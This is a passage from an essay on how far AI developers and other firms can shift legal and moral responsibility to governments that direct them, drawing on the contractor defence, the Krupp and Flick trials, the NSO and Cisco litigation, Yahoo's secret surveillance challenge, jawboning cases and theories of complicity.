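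The third condition depends on what the developer knew. If its engineers found that the new version relied too heavily on old images and told the Pentagon, the developer has met the condition, even if officials ignored the warning. If the engineers reported the problem only internally and the Pentagon did not know of it, the developer loses the defence. If they never tested for the problem, they had nothing to disclose, because Boyle requires warnings only about dangers "known to the supplier". A developer that avoids testing may therefore be safer in court than one that finds a problem and does not report it. Thompson would not accept that kind of ignorance as an excuse.

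If the developer failed any of the three conditions, the nurse could still lose. She would have to prove, probably using classified records, that the model was defective and that its mistake contributed to the strike. A judge might dismiss the case to protect state secrets or to avoid second-guessing a military judgement. If the developer ran the model on its own servers, a court might also treat the model as a service and ask, as in Hencely, whether the military had directed or authorised the specific conduct.

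### When nobody is left to sue

Suppose the developer meets all three conditions because the Pentagon chose the dangerous feature, understood the risk and received what it ordered. If the nurse then sued the government, she would almost certainly fail. The government is immune from claims over discretionary decisions, such as the choice of a design, and over the military's combat activities in wartime. It is also immune from claims that arise in foreign countries.

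The closest real case is Iran Air Flight 655. In July 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes mistook the airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the US government and companies that had helped build the ship's computerised combat system. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both. Hencely may have weakened the part of that ruling that protected the companies, though they could still argue that the decision to fire was the military's own. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability, to settle a case Iran had brought in the International Court of Justice.

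Under Boyle, a successful contractor defence will probably leave neither the developer nor the state liable, because the defence is based on the government's own immunity. A supplier escapes liability by showing that the government made a protected choice, and nobody can sue the government over a protected choice.

When the defence fails, the company may have to pay for the government's mistakes as well as its own. Alito wrote in Hencely that both Fluor and the military may be responsible for the bombing. In such a case, South Carolina law lets the victim recover full compensation from either wrongdoer. The military is immune, so Fluor may have to pay all of it. Its lawyers can blame the absent military, the "empty chair" at trial, but to avoid paying compensation they would have to persuade the jury that the military was solely responsible. CACI sought reimbursement from the United States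 for the damages it owed, but the Fourth Circuit held in March that the government was immune from that claim too.

Alito saw this unfairness as a reason to stop suits like Hencely's, but it is a better reason for Congress to let victims recover the government's share of the damages from the government. The trial may reveal what the military did, but the court cannot make the military pay, so the trial would not hold the military accountable in Bovens's strict sense.

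Congress would have to do more than name the government as the defendant. People who blamed their illnesses on atomic weapons tests could no longer sue the contractors, so they had to sue the United States. Courts dismissed their claims because the government had made discretionary decisions about how to run the tests. In 1990, 28 years after the last atmospheric test in Nevada, Congress apologised on behalf of the nation and created a compensation programme for some of those exposed.

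## Companies accused of a share in state abuses: Krupp, NSO Group and Cisco

The contractor defence protects suppliers to the US government, so a company accused of helping another state needs a different argument. German industrialists told American judges in the 1940s that the Nazi state had compelled them to use forced labour. The Israeli spyware company NSO Group claimed to share the immunity of the governments that bought its product. Cisco, an American maker of networking equipment, argued that US law gave its accusers no right to sue, and the Supreme Court agreed in June 2026.

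### The plea that worked for four of Flick's managers

During the Second World War, the German government supplied industry with the labour of civilians deported from occupied countries, prisoners of war and concentration camp inmates. Friedrich Flick controlled a large group of coal, iron and steel companies that used this labour. In 1947 he and five colleagues stood trial before an American military tribunal at Nuremberg.

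Under the law that governed the trial, a government order did not free anyone from responsibility for a crime, though judges could take it into account when choosing the punishment. The defendants therefore had to rely on the threat behind the order, and they pleaded necessity. Using an American textbook, the judges defined necessity as requiring that the accused acted to avoid a "serious and irreparable" evil, had no other adequate way to escape it, and did nothing out of proportion to it.

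The judges rejected the prosecution's argument that no danger had been immediate enough for the defence to apply, according to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949). The authorities treated anything that might slow war production as sabotage, and sometimes punished it with death. The judges wrote that denying the defence in such conditions might look like "wreaking vengeance rather than administering justice". They acquitted four of the six men on the forced-labour charge.

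The judges convicted Flick and his colleague Bernhard Weiss over a single episode. With Flick's approval, Weiss had sought a larger production quota for railway freight cars and helped to obtain many Russian prisoners of war to build them. The plant's management had the idea because it wanted to keep the factory near full capacity, and no official had demanded it. Flick and Weiss had lived under the same secret police as the four men who went free, but fear of the police did not explain why they had asked for more work and more prisoners. Weiss received two and a half years in prison. Flick received seven, partly for plunder in occupied territory and for giving money to the SS.

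### Why Krupp's managers failed

Alfried Krupp, who owned Germany's best-known arms manufacturer, went on trial at Nuremberg in November 1947 with eleven of the firm's officials. Prosecutors alleged that over about five years the firm had used more than 55,000 foreign workers, 18,000 prisoners of war and 5,000 concentration camp inmates. The defendants replied that a government ministry had set their production quotas, that they could find no other workers, and that they would have suffered terribly if they had refused.

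The Krupp judges accepted necessity as a possible defence and applied it rather generously. They considered what each defendant had honestly believed about the danger, not what a reasonable person would have believed, and assumed for the sake of argument that the regime was as oppressive as the defence claimed. But they held that the threat must have made the accused do "what otherwise he would not have done", in a passage reproduced in the commission's report on *The Krupp Trial*. A defendant has no excuse if his own will "coincides" with the will of whoever is threatening him. The judges found that Krupp had an "ardent desire" for forced labour, whereas the Flick tribunal had found that its defendants did not want it, except in the freight-car episode.

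A company can want what the state wants and still be unable to refuse it. Suppose a gunman orders a night watchman to open a warehouse, not knowing that the watchman had already agreed to let other thieves in that evening. The watchman couldn't safely have refused, but the gun is a poor excuse, because he was going to open the warehouse anyway. The Krupp judges treated the firm's managers in roughly this way.

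Courts can rarely establish what a manager would have done without threats. They can more easily establish whether he asked for more than the state demanded, as Weiss did. This evidence is useful but can mislead, because a frightened manager may also ask for extra workers, either to meet his quota or because looking enthusiastic seems safest.

The Krupp judges had a second reason, which would have made even a manager who hated the whole programme guilty. They thought that the worst likely penalty for refusing slave labour was that Krupp would lose the plant and the others would lose their jobs. The defence's own evidence included the case of a General Thoenissen, whom the High Command had dismissed for refusing to deport French workers. The Nuernberg Military Tribunal added that even in a concentration camp, the defendants would have been no worse off than the thousands of people they exposed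 daily to starvation and air raids.

The two tribunals therefore disagreed about how dangerous it was to refuse. The Flick judges stressed the secret police and the death sentences, while the Krupp judges pointed out that Krupp's officials were important men with influential friends. Both may have been right about their own defendants, though it is doubtful that Flick's managers were much less well connected.

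The Krupp defendants also contradicted themselves. They said they had not dared to disobey, but also that they had bravely defied the Gestapo to help their workers. For example, the defence claimed that the firm had fully backed a company doctor who did not want to obey a Gestapo order to interfere with the pregnancies of women deported from the east. If so, the firm's managers could defy the Gestapo on at least one matter and had to explain why they had obeyed on so many others.

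Krupp's managers also argued that German authorities had approved their seizures of factories and machinery abroad. The judges answered that encouragement from other wrongdoers does not excuse a wrongdoer, according to extracts in *United States v. Alfried Krupp et al*, a teaching page of the International Committee of the Red Cross. One judge, William Wilkins, would also have convicted Krupp over an Austrian metalworks. The firm had tried for years to buy it from a bank that would not sell. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, senior Nazis forced the bank to sell to Krupp for less than a third of Krupp's own valuation. The other judges thought they had no jurisdiction over this purchase, but if Wilkins described it correctly, the company was using the state's power to get something it had long wanted.

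The tribunal convicted eleven of the twelve men over forced labour. Vanderbilt University, which holds a collection on the trial, describes a "wholesale rejection" of the necessity argument. The defence did fail, but the judges had left it open to a defendant who could prove it. They sentenced Alfried Krupp to twelve years in prison and confiscated his property.

In early 1951 the American high commissioner in Germany, John McCloy, freed Krupp before the end of his sentence and returned his property. Flick had left prison the year before. A court had held both men accountable in Bovens's strict sense, but officials trying to rebuild West Germany then lifted much of the punishment.

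Nothing AI developers have done at a government's request is comparable to forced labour, but the Krupp judges' questions also apply to much smaller matters. If OpenAI would have staged the release of GPT-5.6 anyway, the White House's request, however forceful, does not explain the delay. The threat of prosecution is a very poor excuse for helping a ministry choose whom to torture, but the requirement of proportion often helps developers, because the same threat is a good excuse for a lesser act such as taking a chatbot offline for eighteen days.

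### NSO Group's claim to immunity

NSO makes Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone and copy its messages. The company says it sells only to government police and intelligence agencies. In 2019 WhatsApp discovered that someone had used its servers to send Pegasus to about 1,400 phones, some of which belonged to journalists, lawyers and human rights activists. WhatsApp and its owner, now called Meta, sued NSO in California that October.

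NSO argued that American courts could not try it because it had acted as an agent of foreign governments. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 broadly protects foreign states, their agencies and the companies they own from lawsuits. NSO was a private company and did not qualify. It relied instead on an older immunity, developed by judges, that can protect individual officials for what they do on a state's behalf.

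In November 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected NSO's claim to immunity. Congress had defined which organisations could share a state's immunity, and the judges would not add private companies to the list. They considered it irrelevant that NSO's customers used Pegasus for police work, a typical function of government. In January 2023 the Supreme Court declined to hear NSO's appeal. If NSO had won, a company could have obtained a government's immunity by selling to it, almost regardless of how much control the government had over the company.

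NSO also argued that its customers were responsible. It has long maintained that they alone operate Pegasus and that its staff cannot see what they collect. Court filings unsealed in November 2024 showed that a customer only entered a phone number, and NSO's system carried out the break-in. According to testimony quoted in the filings, NSO decided whether to attack through WhatsApp, and customers did not care which route it used as long as they got the intelligence. NSO developed new methods after WhatsApp blocked earlier ones, and kept using one of them after WhatsApp sued. It had also disconnected ten customers for misusing Pegasus, so it could cut off a government's access.

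Most of this is consistent with NSO's statement that its customers chose the targets and kept the intelligence. The customer made the operational decision of whose phone to attack, and NSO decided how to get in. WhatsApp sued over how NSO got in, specifically what NSO had done to WhatsApp's servers, so it did not have to prove which government had spied on which journalist.

In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton held NSO liable under federal and Californian hacking laws and for breaching WhatsApp's terms of service. She also penalised the company for failing to hand over the Pegasus source code as she had ordered. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $445,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages.

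Five months later Hamilton reduced the punitive damages to about $4 million, nine times the compensation. American courts seldom allow a higher ratio unless the conduct was exceptionally bad, and she thought there had been too few cases about smartphone spying to put NSO's conduct in that category. She also permanently barred the company from targeting WhatsApp. NSO appealed and asked for the ban to be suspended in the meantime, saying it might put the company out of business. If that is true, the ban is a much heavier consequence than the damages.

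The compensation covered what WhatsApp had spent responding to the attack. The people whose phones NSO's customers had hacked were not parties to the case and received nothing from the verdict. None of the governments had to explain why it had targeted them.

### The allegations against Cisco

Falun Gong is a spiritual movement that the Chinese Communist Party banned in 1999. The Chinese authorities have since detained many of its followers and tortured some to make them renounce their beliefs. In 2011 a group of followers and their relatives sued Cisco and two of its executives in California. They alleged that Cisco had helped design and build the Golden Shield, a national system for monitoring the internet, and that Chinese officials used it to find them.

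Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) details allegations that Cisco did far more than sell ordinary equipment. According to the complaint, Chinese engineers could not build the surveillance system themselves, so the Chinese Communist Party invited American companies to submit designs. The plaintiffs also allege that Cisco's marketing material in China promised to adapt its technology to the campaign against Falun Gong, and that internal files repeated the party's insults about the group's members. Cisco's engineers in San Jose then allegedly created software that recognised followers by their patterns of internet use. Officials allegedly used information from the system during torture sessions, including details about victims' families.

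Cisco has denied this since the suit began, saying that it sold China the same standard equipment it sells elsewhere and did not customise its products for censorship or repression. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supported Cisco in court, points out that Commerce Department rules permitted its sales to Chinese police. That permission is a defence to a charge of illegal exporting, but a permitted sale can still assist a crime if the seller designed the product for that purpose.

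No judge or jury has decided which account is true. Cisco asked the court to dismiss the case before trial. At that stage, courts assume the plaintiffs' factual claims are correct and ask only whether the law would give them a remedy. A trial judge dismissed the case in 2014. The Ninth Circuit revived the main claims in 2023, and the Supreme Court reversed that decision on 23 June 2026.

### What the Supreme Court decided

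The plaintiffs relied on two statutes. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims for wrongs that violate international law, but does not list those wrongs. In 2004 the Supreme Court suggested that judges could, very cautiously, recognise a few new kinds of claim. Lower courts then heard cases about torture, forced labour and genocide, some of them against companies accused of aiding and abetting, which means knowingly helping someone else commit a wrong.

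Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six of the nine justices, ended this for two main reasons. Claims of this kind usually require a judge to decide whether a foreign government has committed atrocities, which may damage American foreign policy. And under the Constitution, she wrote, creating rights to sue is a job for Congress. In 2004 the Court had imagined a small class of cases in which judges could create such rights without intruding on Congress, but Barrett concluded that "this class is a null set". She left alone three claims that lawyers already recognised in the eighteenth century, for piracy, offences against ambassadors and violations of safe conduct. Since judges could not create a claim for torture under this statute, they could not create one for helping a torturer either.

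The second statute, the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, does create a right to sue, and one plaintiff, an American citizen, had used it against the two executives. It applies to an individual who "subjects" someone to torture. Barrett held that this word covers people who cause torture, including those who order it, but not everyone who assists. She reasoned that Congress says so when it wants accomplices to pay damages. White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* notes that only Sotomayor dissented on this point.

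Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined Sotomayor in dissenting on the older statute. Sotomayor asked why judges may hear claims for piracy, which the statute does not mention, but not for torture. She also doubted that the case threatened foreign policy. Presidents and Congress had condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong for years, the defendant was an American company, and China had not objected to the suit, though it had objected to an earlier one against Chinese officials. She would have let judges weigh such risks case by case. The courts had not been overwhelmed, either. One study had counted about 300 suits under the statute by 2022, 52 of them successful.

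Her point about foreign policy is persuasive in this case but less so as a general rule, because the next case might involve an ally in the middle of a war. Barrett's argument about Congress is harder to answer, but it concerns who should create a right to sue, not whether Cisco behaved well. In the Supreme Court, Cisco did not dispute that international law prohibits helping a torturer. It argued that Congress had not authorised such suits, as Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win* (2026) reported. Barrett acknowledged that these cases often involve "heinous and inhumane acts", and suggested that the political branches or other international actors might provide a remedy.

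The Court decided only that these plaintiffs could not hold Cisco liable under these two laws, so Cisco cannot fairly cite the ruling as proof that it did nothing wrong. If the allegations are true, it bears heavy responsibility for what happened. Three weeks after the ruling, CACI (2026) cited it when asking the Fourth Circuit to have the Abu Ghraib case dismissed.

### Acts of the state and the people behind them

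International law has rules for when a state is responsible for the acts of private people. The main statement of these rules is the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Courts and governments often treat the Articles as an accurate account of the law, although the Articles are not a treaty. Under Article 8, a state is responsible for the conduct of a person or group acting on its instructions, or under its direction or control. If an intelligence agency told a company's engineers to break into a particular phone, the break-in could count as the state's own act.

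Attributing the conduct to the state would not clear the engineers, because Article 58 preserves any responsibility that individuals have under international law for what they do on a state's behalf. The state may have to answer alongside them. The Krupp judges had likewise held that the laws of war bind private individuals as well as officials and soldiers.

But Article 58 only leaves open the question of individual responsibility. It does not make anyone guilty or create a court to try them. It concerns individuals, and lawyers still disagree about how far companies themselves have duties under international law. At Nuremberg, prosecutors charged Krupp's managers, not the firm. Article 8 also covers less than companies might hope, because a state does not direct how a product is designed merely by buying it.

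### Why the outcomes differed

Cisco won even though it was accused of the graver conduct, helping the Chinese authorities find and torture people. NSO lost over a break-in to another company's servers. The main difference is that Congress had passed a law against hacking that allows victims to sue, but nothing equally clear about helping a foreign government to torture.

The Allied powers occupying Germany had also given the Nuremberg judges a law that expressly covered accomplices, including anyone who was an accessory to a war crime, abetted it or took "a consenting part" in it. Barrett found no express provision for accomplices in either American statute. The Allies had also captured the defendants and many of their documents, and no longer had to worry about offending the German government. The Falun Gong plaintiffs, by contrast, were asking an American court to examine the conduct of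 a powerful state that still existed.

The companies also blamed the state in different ways. Krupp's managers admitted using forced labour but claimed the state had compelled them, which allowed the judges to examine their motives and what would have happened to them if they had refused. NSO claimed immunity, which would have prevented this kind of examination, but the claim failed and the evidence about how Pegasus worked became public. Cisco never had to prove that China had compelled it or had made the important decisions. Fifteen years after the suit began, its executives have not had to explain the marketing material to a jury.

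Few plaintiffs won under the Alien Tort Statute, but some obtained settlements worth millions of dollars because companies wanted to avoid a trial. White & Case expects these payments to fall now that the ruling in Cisco's favour has weakened the threat of a trial.

A technology company that helps a foreign government abuse people can still be sued under laws other than the Alien Tort Statute. Livshiz, Harkness and colleagues list claims under state injury law, foreign law and a federal human trafficking statute that expressly covers accomplices in *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses*. They also expect campaigners to put more pressure on investors and to seek sanctions. Palestinians whose calls were in Unit 8200's archive could not now use the Alien Tort Statute to sue Microsoft for aiding surveillance. They might have a better chance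 in Europe, because the recordings were reportedly on servers in the Netherlands, but they would first have to prove whose calls the archive contained.

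## When a developer should say publicly that a decision was not its own

The lawsuit against Cisco lasted fifteen years and ended without any court establishing what the company had done for the Chinese authorities. When courts are this slow, the public has to rely on what companies and governments say about their own decisions. A developer that says a decision was the government's may be giving people information they need or trying to avoid questions about its own part.

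### What a developer can do

A developer that receives an unwelcome government instruction can comply without telling anyone, or comply and name the government as the source, with or without adding that it disagrees. It can also challenge the instruction in court, or it can refuse, which under an existing contract may mean withdrawing from the work.

Developers often combine these responses. Anthropic obeyed the order on Fable, named the government and disputed the evidence, but did not sue. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, said the government had asked it to, and criticised the arrangement only mildly.

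Naming the government is useful even if the developer agrees with its decision. Suppose a health ministry asks a developer to stop its chatbot from discussing a weight-loss drug. If the developer complies silently, a pharmacist who notices the change will probably assume the company has become more cautious, and will complain to the company instead of the ministry. Naming the ministry lets her know where to complain. The developer's opinion of the ministry is less useful to her, unless it comes with evidence.

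A lawsuit costs more than a press statement and may antagonise a customer or regulator, so it is better evidence that the company means what it says. A judge can also order both sides to produce documents. But a company can fight a lawsuit without the public hearing of it.

### Yahoo's secret lawsuit

In 2007 the US government used a new surveillance law, the Protect America Act, to demand data about Yahoo's users. Yahoo believed the demand violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches, according to The Daily Dot. It challenged the demand in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret. In a post quoted in Common Dreams' *How US Govt Bullied Yahoo! over NSA Access to User Data* (2014), Yahoo's general counsel, Ron Bell, wrote that the government had at one point threatened to fine the company $250,000 a day. Yahoo lost both the case and its appeal.

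The law forbade Yahoo to tell its users any of this. The appeals court published a version of its ruling in January 2009 but removed the company's name. In 2013 the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents that listed Yahoo among the companies supplying data to PRISM, an NSA surveillance programme. Users who read the list had good reason to think that Yahoo had cooperated willingly.

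After the leak, Yahoo asked for the records to be unsealed, according to The Next Web's *Yahoo reveals it faced $250,000 per day fines from the US* (2014). In September 2014, Yahoo announced the release of about 1,500 pages, The Intercept (2014) reported. Some passages stayed secret, and Bell wrote that they were "unknown even to our team".

A company under a gag order can hardly do better than Yahoo did. Yahoo could not name the government, so it contested the demand in the only forum available and disclosed the fight when it was allowed to. By then it had documents to support its account, whereas a company that had complied quietly could only have claimed that it had private doubts. Yahoo's conduct also indicates that a company ordered to keep quiet about a demand can still avoid volunteering false assurances, such as telling users that it never hands over their messages in bulk.

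Yahoo's challenge may have made things worse for users of other services. ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine* reports that the government, with the court's permission, showed documents from the case to other technology companies to persuade them to hand over data. A company that goes to court and loses gives the government a precedent, which is a reason to choose a strong case and argue it well. But if companies never sue, the government is also free to insist that its demands are lawful. Yahoo's competitors learned of the ruling years before Yahoo's users did, so secrecy let the government use its victory without having to defend it in public.

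### Zuckerberg's letter

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, had much more freedom to speak. On 26 August 2024 he wrote to Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, that senior Biden administration officials had "repeatedly pressured" the company for months in 2021 to remove some posts about COVID-19, including humour and satire (Meta, 2024). He called the pressure wrong and added, "I regret that we were not more outspoken about it."

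Yet Zuckerberg wrote that the company, not the officials, had made the final choice about what to remove, and that "we own our decisions". Anchorage Daily News' *Zuckerberg says Biden White House pressured Facebook over some COVID-19 content* (2024) noted that this was consistent with a Supreme Court ruling two months earlier, in which the justices found too little evidence linking government pressure to the removal of particular posts.

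Zuckerberg's letter shows that a company can report government pressure and still accept responsibility for giving in to it, though developers tend to write as if they had to choose. The letter gives readers reason to ask officials why they applied the pressure and Meta why it went along.

The letter's main defect is that it came three years late. If Zuckerberg had spoken out in 2021, a user whose joke Facebook had removed could have complained to the White House, and reporters could have asked officials to justify the pressure while they were still applying it. By August 2024 most of the argument was about the past, and the presidential election was ten weeks away. Zuckerberg may have been sincere, but he was also telling a powerful Republican what Republicans had been saying for years.

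Zuckerberg also risked little by taking responsibility for the decision. He controls a majority of Meta's votes, so shareholders could not dismiss him over it. Thompson's warning about leaders who ritually take responsibility applies here. A better letter would have listed what officials asked for, which requests Meta refused, and which posts it would have left up without the pressure.

### When persuasion becomes coercion

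American courts have had to decide when officials are threatening a company rather than arguing with it. The main recent case is the Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran the New York department that regulates insurers and banks. The National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns for gun owners, alleged that she used her position to make insurers stop doing business with it.

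According to the NRA, Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's in February 2018 and mentioned technical breaches of insurance law. She allegedly said she would be less interested in pursuing these if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and Lloyd's agreed. All nine justices held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. An official may criticise a group as forcefully as she likes and urge others to shun it, but may not use the state's power to punish or suppress its speech through a third party.

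Courts ask whether a reasonable person would understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress speech. They consider the official's words and tone, her authority over the company, whether the company took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences. No single factor is decisive. The threat need not be explicit, and an offer to overlook an offence can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute one.

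Lutnick's conversation with OpenAI about GPT-5.6 would fit several of these points fairly well. He had signed the order against Anthropic twelve days earlier, he reportedly warned OpenAI not to go ahead without more approvals, and OpenAI complied. A judge might well call that coercion. But Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson stressed in a separate opinion in Vullo that coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment, because governments coerce people lawfully every day. OpenAI would have had to show that officials were suppressing or punishing speech, and the officials could answer that they were worried about hacking. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects the release of a model.

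*The Jawboning Cases End with a Bang Disguised by a Whimper*, an article published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposes a simpler rule based on what the official threatened, what authority could justify the threat, and what power the official had to carry it out. ("Jawboning" is informal government pressure on private parties.) An advantage of this rule is that it focuses on the official's power, so even an alarming letter from a junior adviser with no power over a company would count for little.

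The law can become clear too late to help the victim. In 2025 a federal appeals court dismissed the NRA's suit against Vullo, holding that she was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

### What Murthy v. Missouri left undecided

Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued federal officials over the pressure that Zuckerberg later described, and over contacts with platforms about elections. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), decided four weeks after *Vullo*, six Supreme Court justices held that none of the plaintiffs had standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to ask for an injunction. The Court therefore did not apply *Vullo*'s reasoning to their claims.

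Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that a plaintiff had to show that a particular official pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform restricted the plaintiff's posts on that topic. Hardly anyone could show this. Facebook had expanded its rules on COVID-19 misinformation in early February 2021, before White House officials began contacting it. The platforms had their own incentives to remove such posts, consulted outside experts, and sometimes told officials that a post broke no rule. But Barrett accepted that the government had played a part in at least some of the platforms' choices.

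The Court therefore did not decide whether any official had coerced a platform, or when government involvement turns a company's decision into the government's own. The lower court had held that this happens when officials coerce a company or "significantly encourage" it, and it took significant encouragement to require active, meaningful control over the decision. Barrett wrote in a footnote that the justices expressed no view on whether that was the right standard. The ruling leaves open whether a developer can correctly say "the government decided" after receiving a strongly worded request.

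Plaintiffs do better when officials publicly take credit for a company's decision. In 2025 Facebook removed a group that shared sightings of immigration agents around Chicago, and Apple removed Eyes Up, an app about immigration enforcement. The people behind the group and the app sued government officials, and on 17 April 2026 Judge Jorge Alonso granted an injunction against them, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi*. According to *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives*, on Eric Goldman's blog, three facts connected the removals to the government: both companies had previously reviewed and accepted the material, they reversed themselves immediately after officials contacted them, and officials then publicly took credit.

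The judge also relied on the difference between demanding and requesting. He cited a statement by Pam Bondi, then attorney general, about another app, ICEBlock, in which she said, "We reached out to Apple today demanding they remove the ICEBlock app" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). In a separate suit over ICEBlock, government lawyers have since argued that Apple may have followed its own incentives. The government disowned a decision in court that it had claimed as its own when the decision was popular with supporters. A precise public account from Apple at the time would have made it much harder for the government to change its position.

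Officials may also be glad to accept blame on behalf of their predecessors, so their statements that "the government did it" can be as self-serving as a company's. In March 2026 the Trump administration settled the Missouri case with a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce. DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish*, points out that the decree binds only three federal bodies, covers the plaintiffs' own posts on five platforms, and contains no admission. Missouri's attorney general nevertheless announced that it "acknowledges" censorship by the Biden administration. The decree's text, in the Missouri Attorney General's Office's *Fully Executed Consent Decree*, refers to evidence of what the plaintiffs "characterize as" a censorship operation. DiResta argues that after the presidency changed hands, the defendant, the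 federal government, wanted to lose.

### What disowning can achieve, and what it risks

Murthy is a good argument for prompt disclosure. The plaintiffs failed largely because they could not connect a particular request to a particular removal, and the platforms knew far more about those connections than they did. If a company announces who asked for what and when, the people affected have evidence to use in court. Legion LegalTech was able to sue the government over Fable eleven days after the shutdown partly because Anthropic had named the order that caused it.

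According to the NRA's complaint, the chairman of Lockton, a broker and one of the group's insurance partners, made a "distraught" phone call to say that the firm would cut all ties with the NRA for fear of losing its licence in New York. Lockton announced the break publicly the next day. The NRA could later cite the call as evidence of coercion, which it could not have done if the chairman had blamed a change of strategy.

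Voters need this information too, because the usual remedy for officials who say objectionable things is to vote them or their bosses out. But the Supreme Court observed in Vullo that the ballot box is "an especially poor check" on threats made in a private meeting. Only the company can disclose such a threat if the official won't.

A developer may reasonably fear that the government will punish it for speaking, as Judge Lin found the Pentagon had punished Anthropic. She suspended the measures less than three weeks after Anthropic sued, but said the Pentagon was free to stop using the company's products. A developer of Anthropic's size can survive losing one customer, but a start-up whose only large customer is a ministry might not. Such a start-up can be excused for waiting, or for telling a legislator privately, but not for giving the public a false reason.

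Secrecy is sometimes justified as well. If intelligence officers ask a developer to restrict an account they believe a foreign spy is using, an announcement would warn the spy. But officials can usually protect a secret by having the company wait or letting it disclose the request without the details. In 2008, Yahoo could have told its users that it had fought and lost a surveillance case, without revealing whom the government was watching.

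Companies also disown decisions to avoid blame. In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood describes how officials and organisations protect themselves by managing the story, passing tasks to others, and adopting procedures that minimise their own discretion. A developer can do all three by signing a contract that leaves every use to the customer, writing a policy of not second-guessing customers, and telling the press that the customer decided. Everything it said could be accurate, and it would still have arranged to avoid accountability.

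A developer can also easily condemn a ministry's use of its model while still billing the ministry and installing updates for the same unit. Philosophers who study complicity have worked out fairly carefully whether such a protest makes a difference.

### Whether protest reduces complicity

Complicity is responsibility for helping in somebody else's wrong. The American philosopher Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it, whether or not their own part made any difference. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved so many aircraft that no single airman's absence would have saved anyone. But each airman intentionally did his share of destroying the city, and for Kutz that makes him accountable for the destruction.

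On this view, an airman who objected to the raid at the briefing and then flew it is still complicit, and so are a company's engineers if they complain about a surveillance project and then build it. Kutz's principle is less clear about a supplier that never meant to join in. A firm may intend only to rent out ordinary storage, even if the tenant is spying on dissidents. But engineers who work with the spies each day to customise the system can hardly deny that they are taking part.

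Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the political theorist Robert Goodin break complicity into parts in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They suggest that the blame for a complicit act depends on four things: how responsible the helper is for helping (R), how bad the main wrong is (B), how much the help contributes to it (C), and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose (S). They combine them roughly as follows:

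Blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily, knew that the act would contribute, and knew that the main act was wrong. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the formula helps show what a protest changes. Suppose a developer supplies a police force with a model that sorts intercepted messages, then learns that the police are using it to find strike organisers. The developer publishes a protest but keeps supplying the model. The protest doesn't change how bad the wrong is (B) or how much the help contributes to it (C). It is evidence that the developer does not share the police force's purpose, so S may fall. But most suppliers want to be paid and have little interest in breaking strikes, so S was probably low already.

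R may even rise, because a developer that has publicly condemned what the police were doing can no longer plead ignorance of it. On this analysis, a company that condemns a use and then carries on can be more blameworthy than one that never looked closely, unless the second company avoided looking on purpose. Protesting makes the company's knowledge easier to prove, but silence isn't morally safer, because the knowledge increases the company's responsibility whether or not it tells anyone.

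Protest reduces a developer's share of responsibility if it changes what happens. If the police stop using the model because of the publicity, there is less wrong to contribute to. If the developer protests and also refuses to send engineers, its contribution is smaller. A critic might object that this makes responsibility depend on luck, since a brave protest that fails would not reduce it. The developer still deserves credit for trying, but that credit should not reduce its responsibility for what it went on supplying.

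Lepora and Goodin also accept that complicity can be the right choice. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, some of the killers controlled refugee camps across the border and took aid meant for the refugees. Aid workers who stayed strengthened the killers, but leaving meant abandoning sick people. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew late that year, while others stayed longer. A supplier can face a milder version of this dilemma if cutting off a ministry's model would endanger people who rely on it. Continuing may then be right, but the company has to argue that it does more good than harm, and saying that it disapproves of the ministry doesn't establish this.

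### Whether blame moves in experiments

A company that blames the government may also hope to be blamed less itself. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher tested whether people blame someone less for an unfair decision when that person has handed it to someone else. They put students in Zurich into groups of four, with a choice between an equal split of five points each and an unequal one that gave two players nine points each and the other two one each. One of the two players who stood to gain could either choose the split or delegate the choice to the other. One of the potential losers could then pay to take points away from the rest of the group.

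The first player received most of the punishment when he chose the unequal split himself, but the punishment fell mainly on the second player when the first delegated and the second chose that split. First players apparently expected this, since about 55% of them delegated when punishment was possible, compared with about 17% when it was not.

A developer that signs an "any lawful use" clause is in some ways like the first player, because it shares in the gains and leaves the ugly choice to someone else. The result suggests that observers will focus on the ministry that made the last decision and overlook the contract that allowed it.

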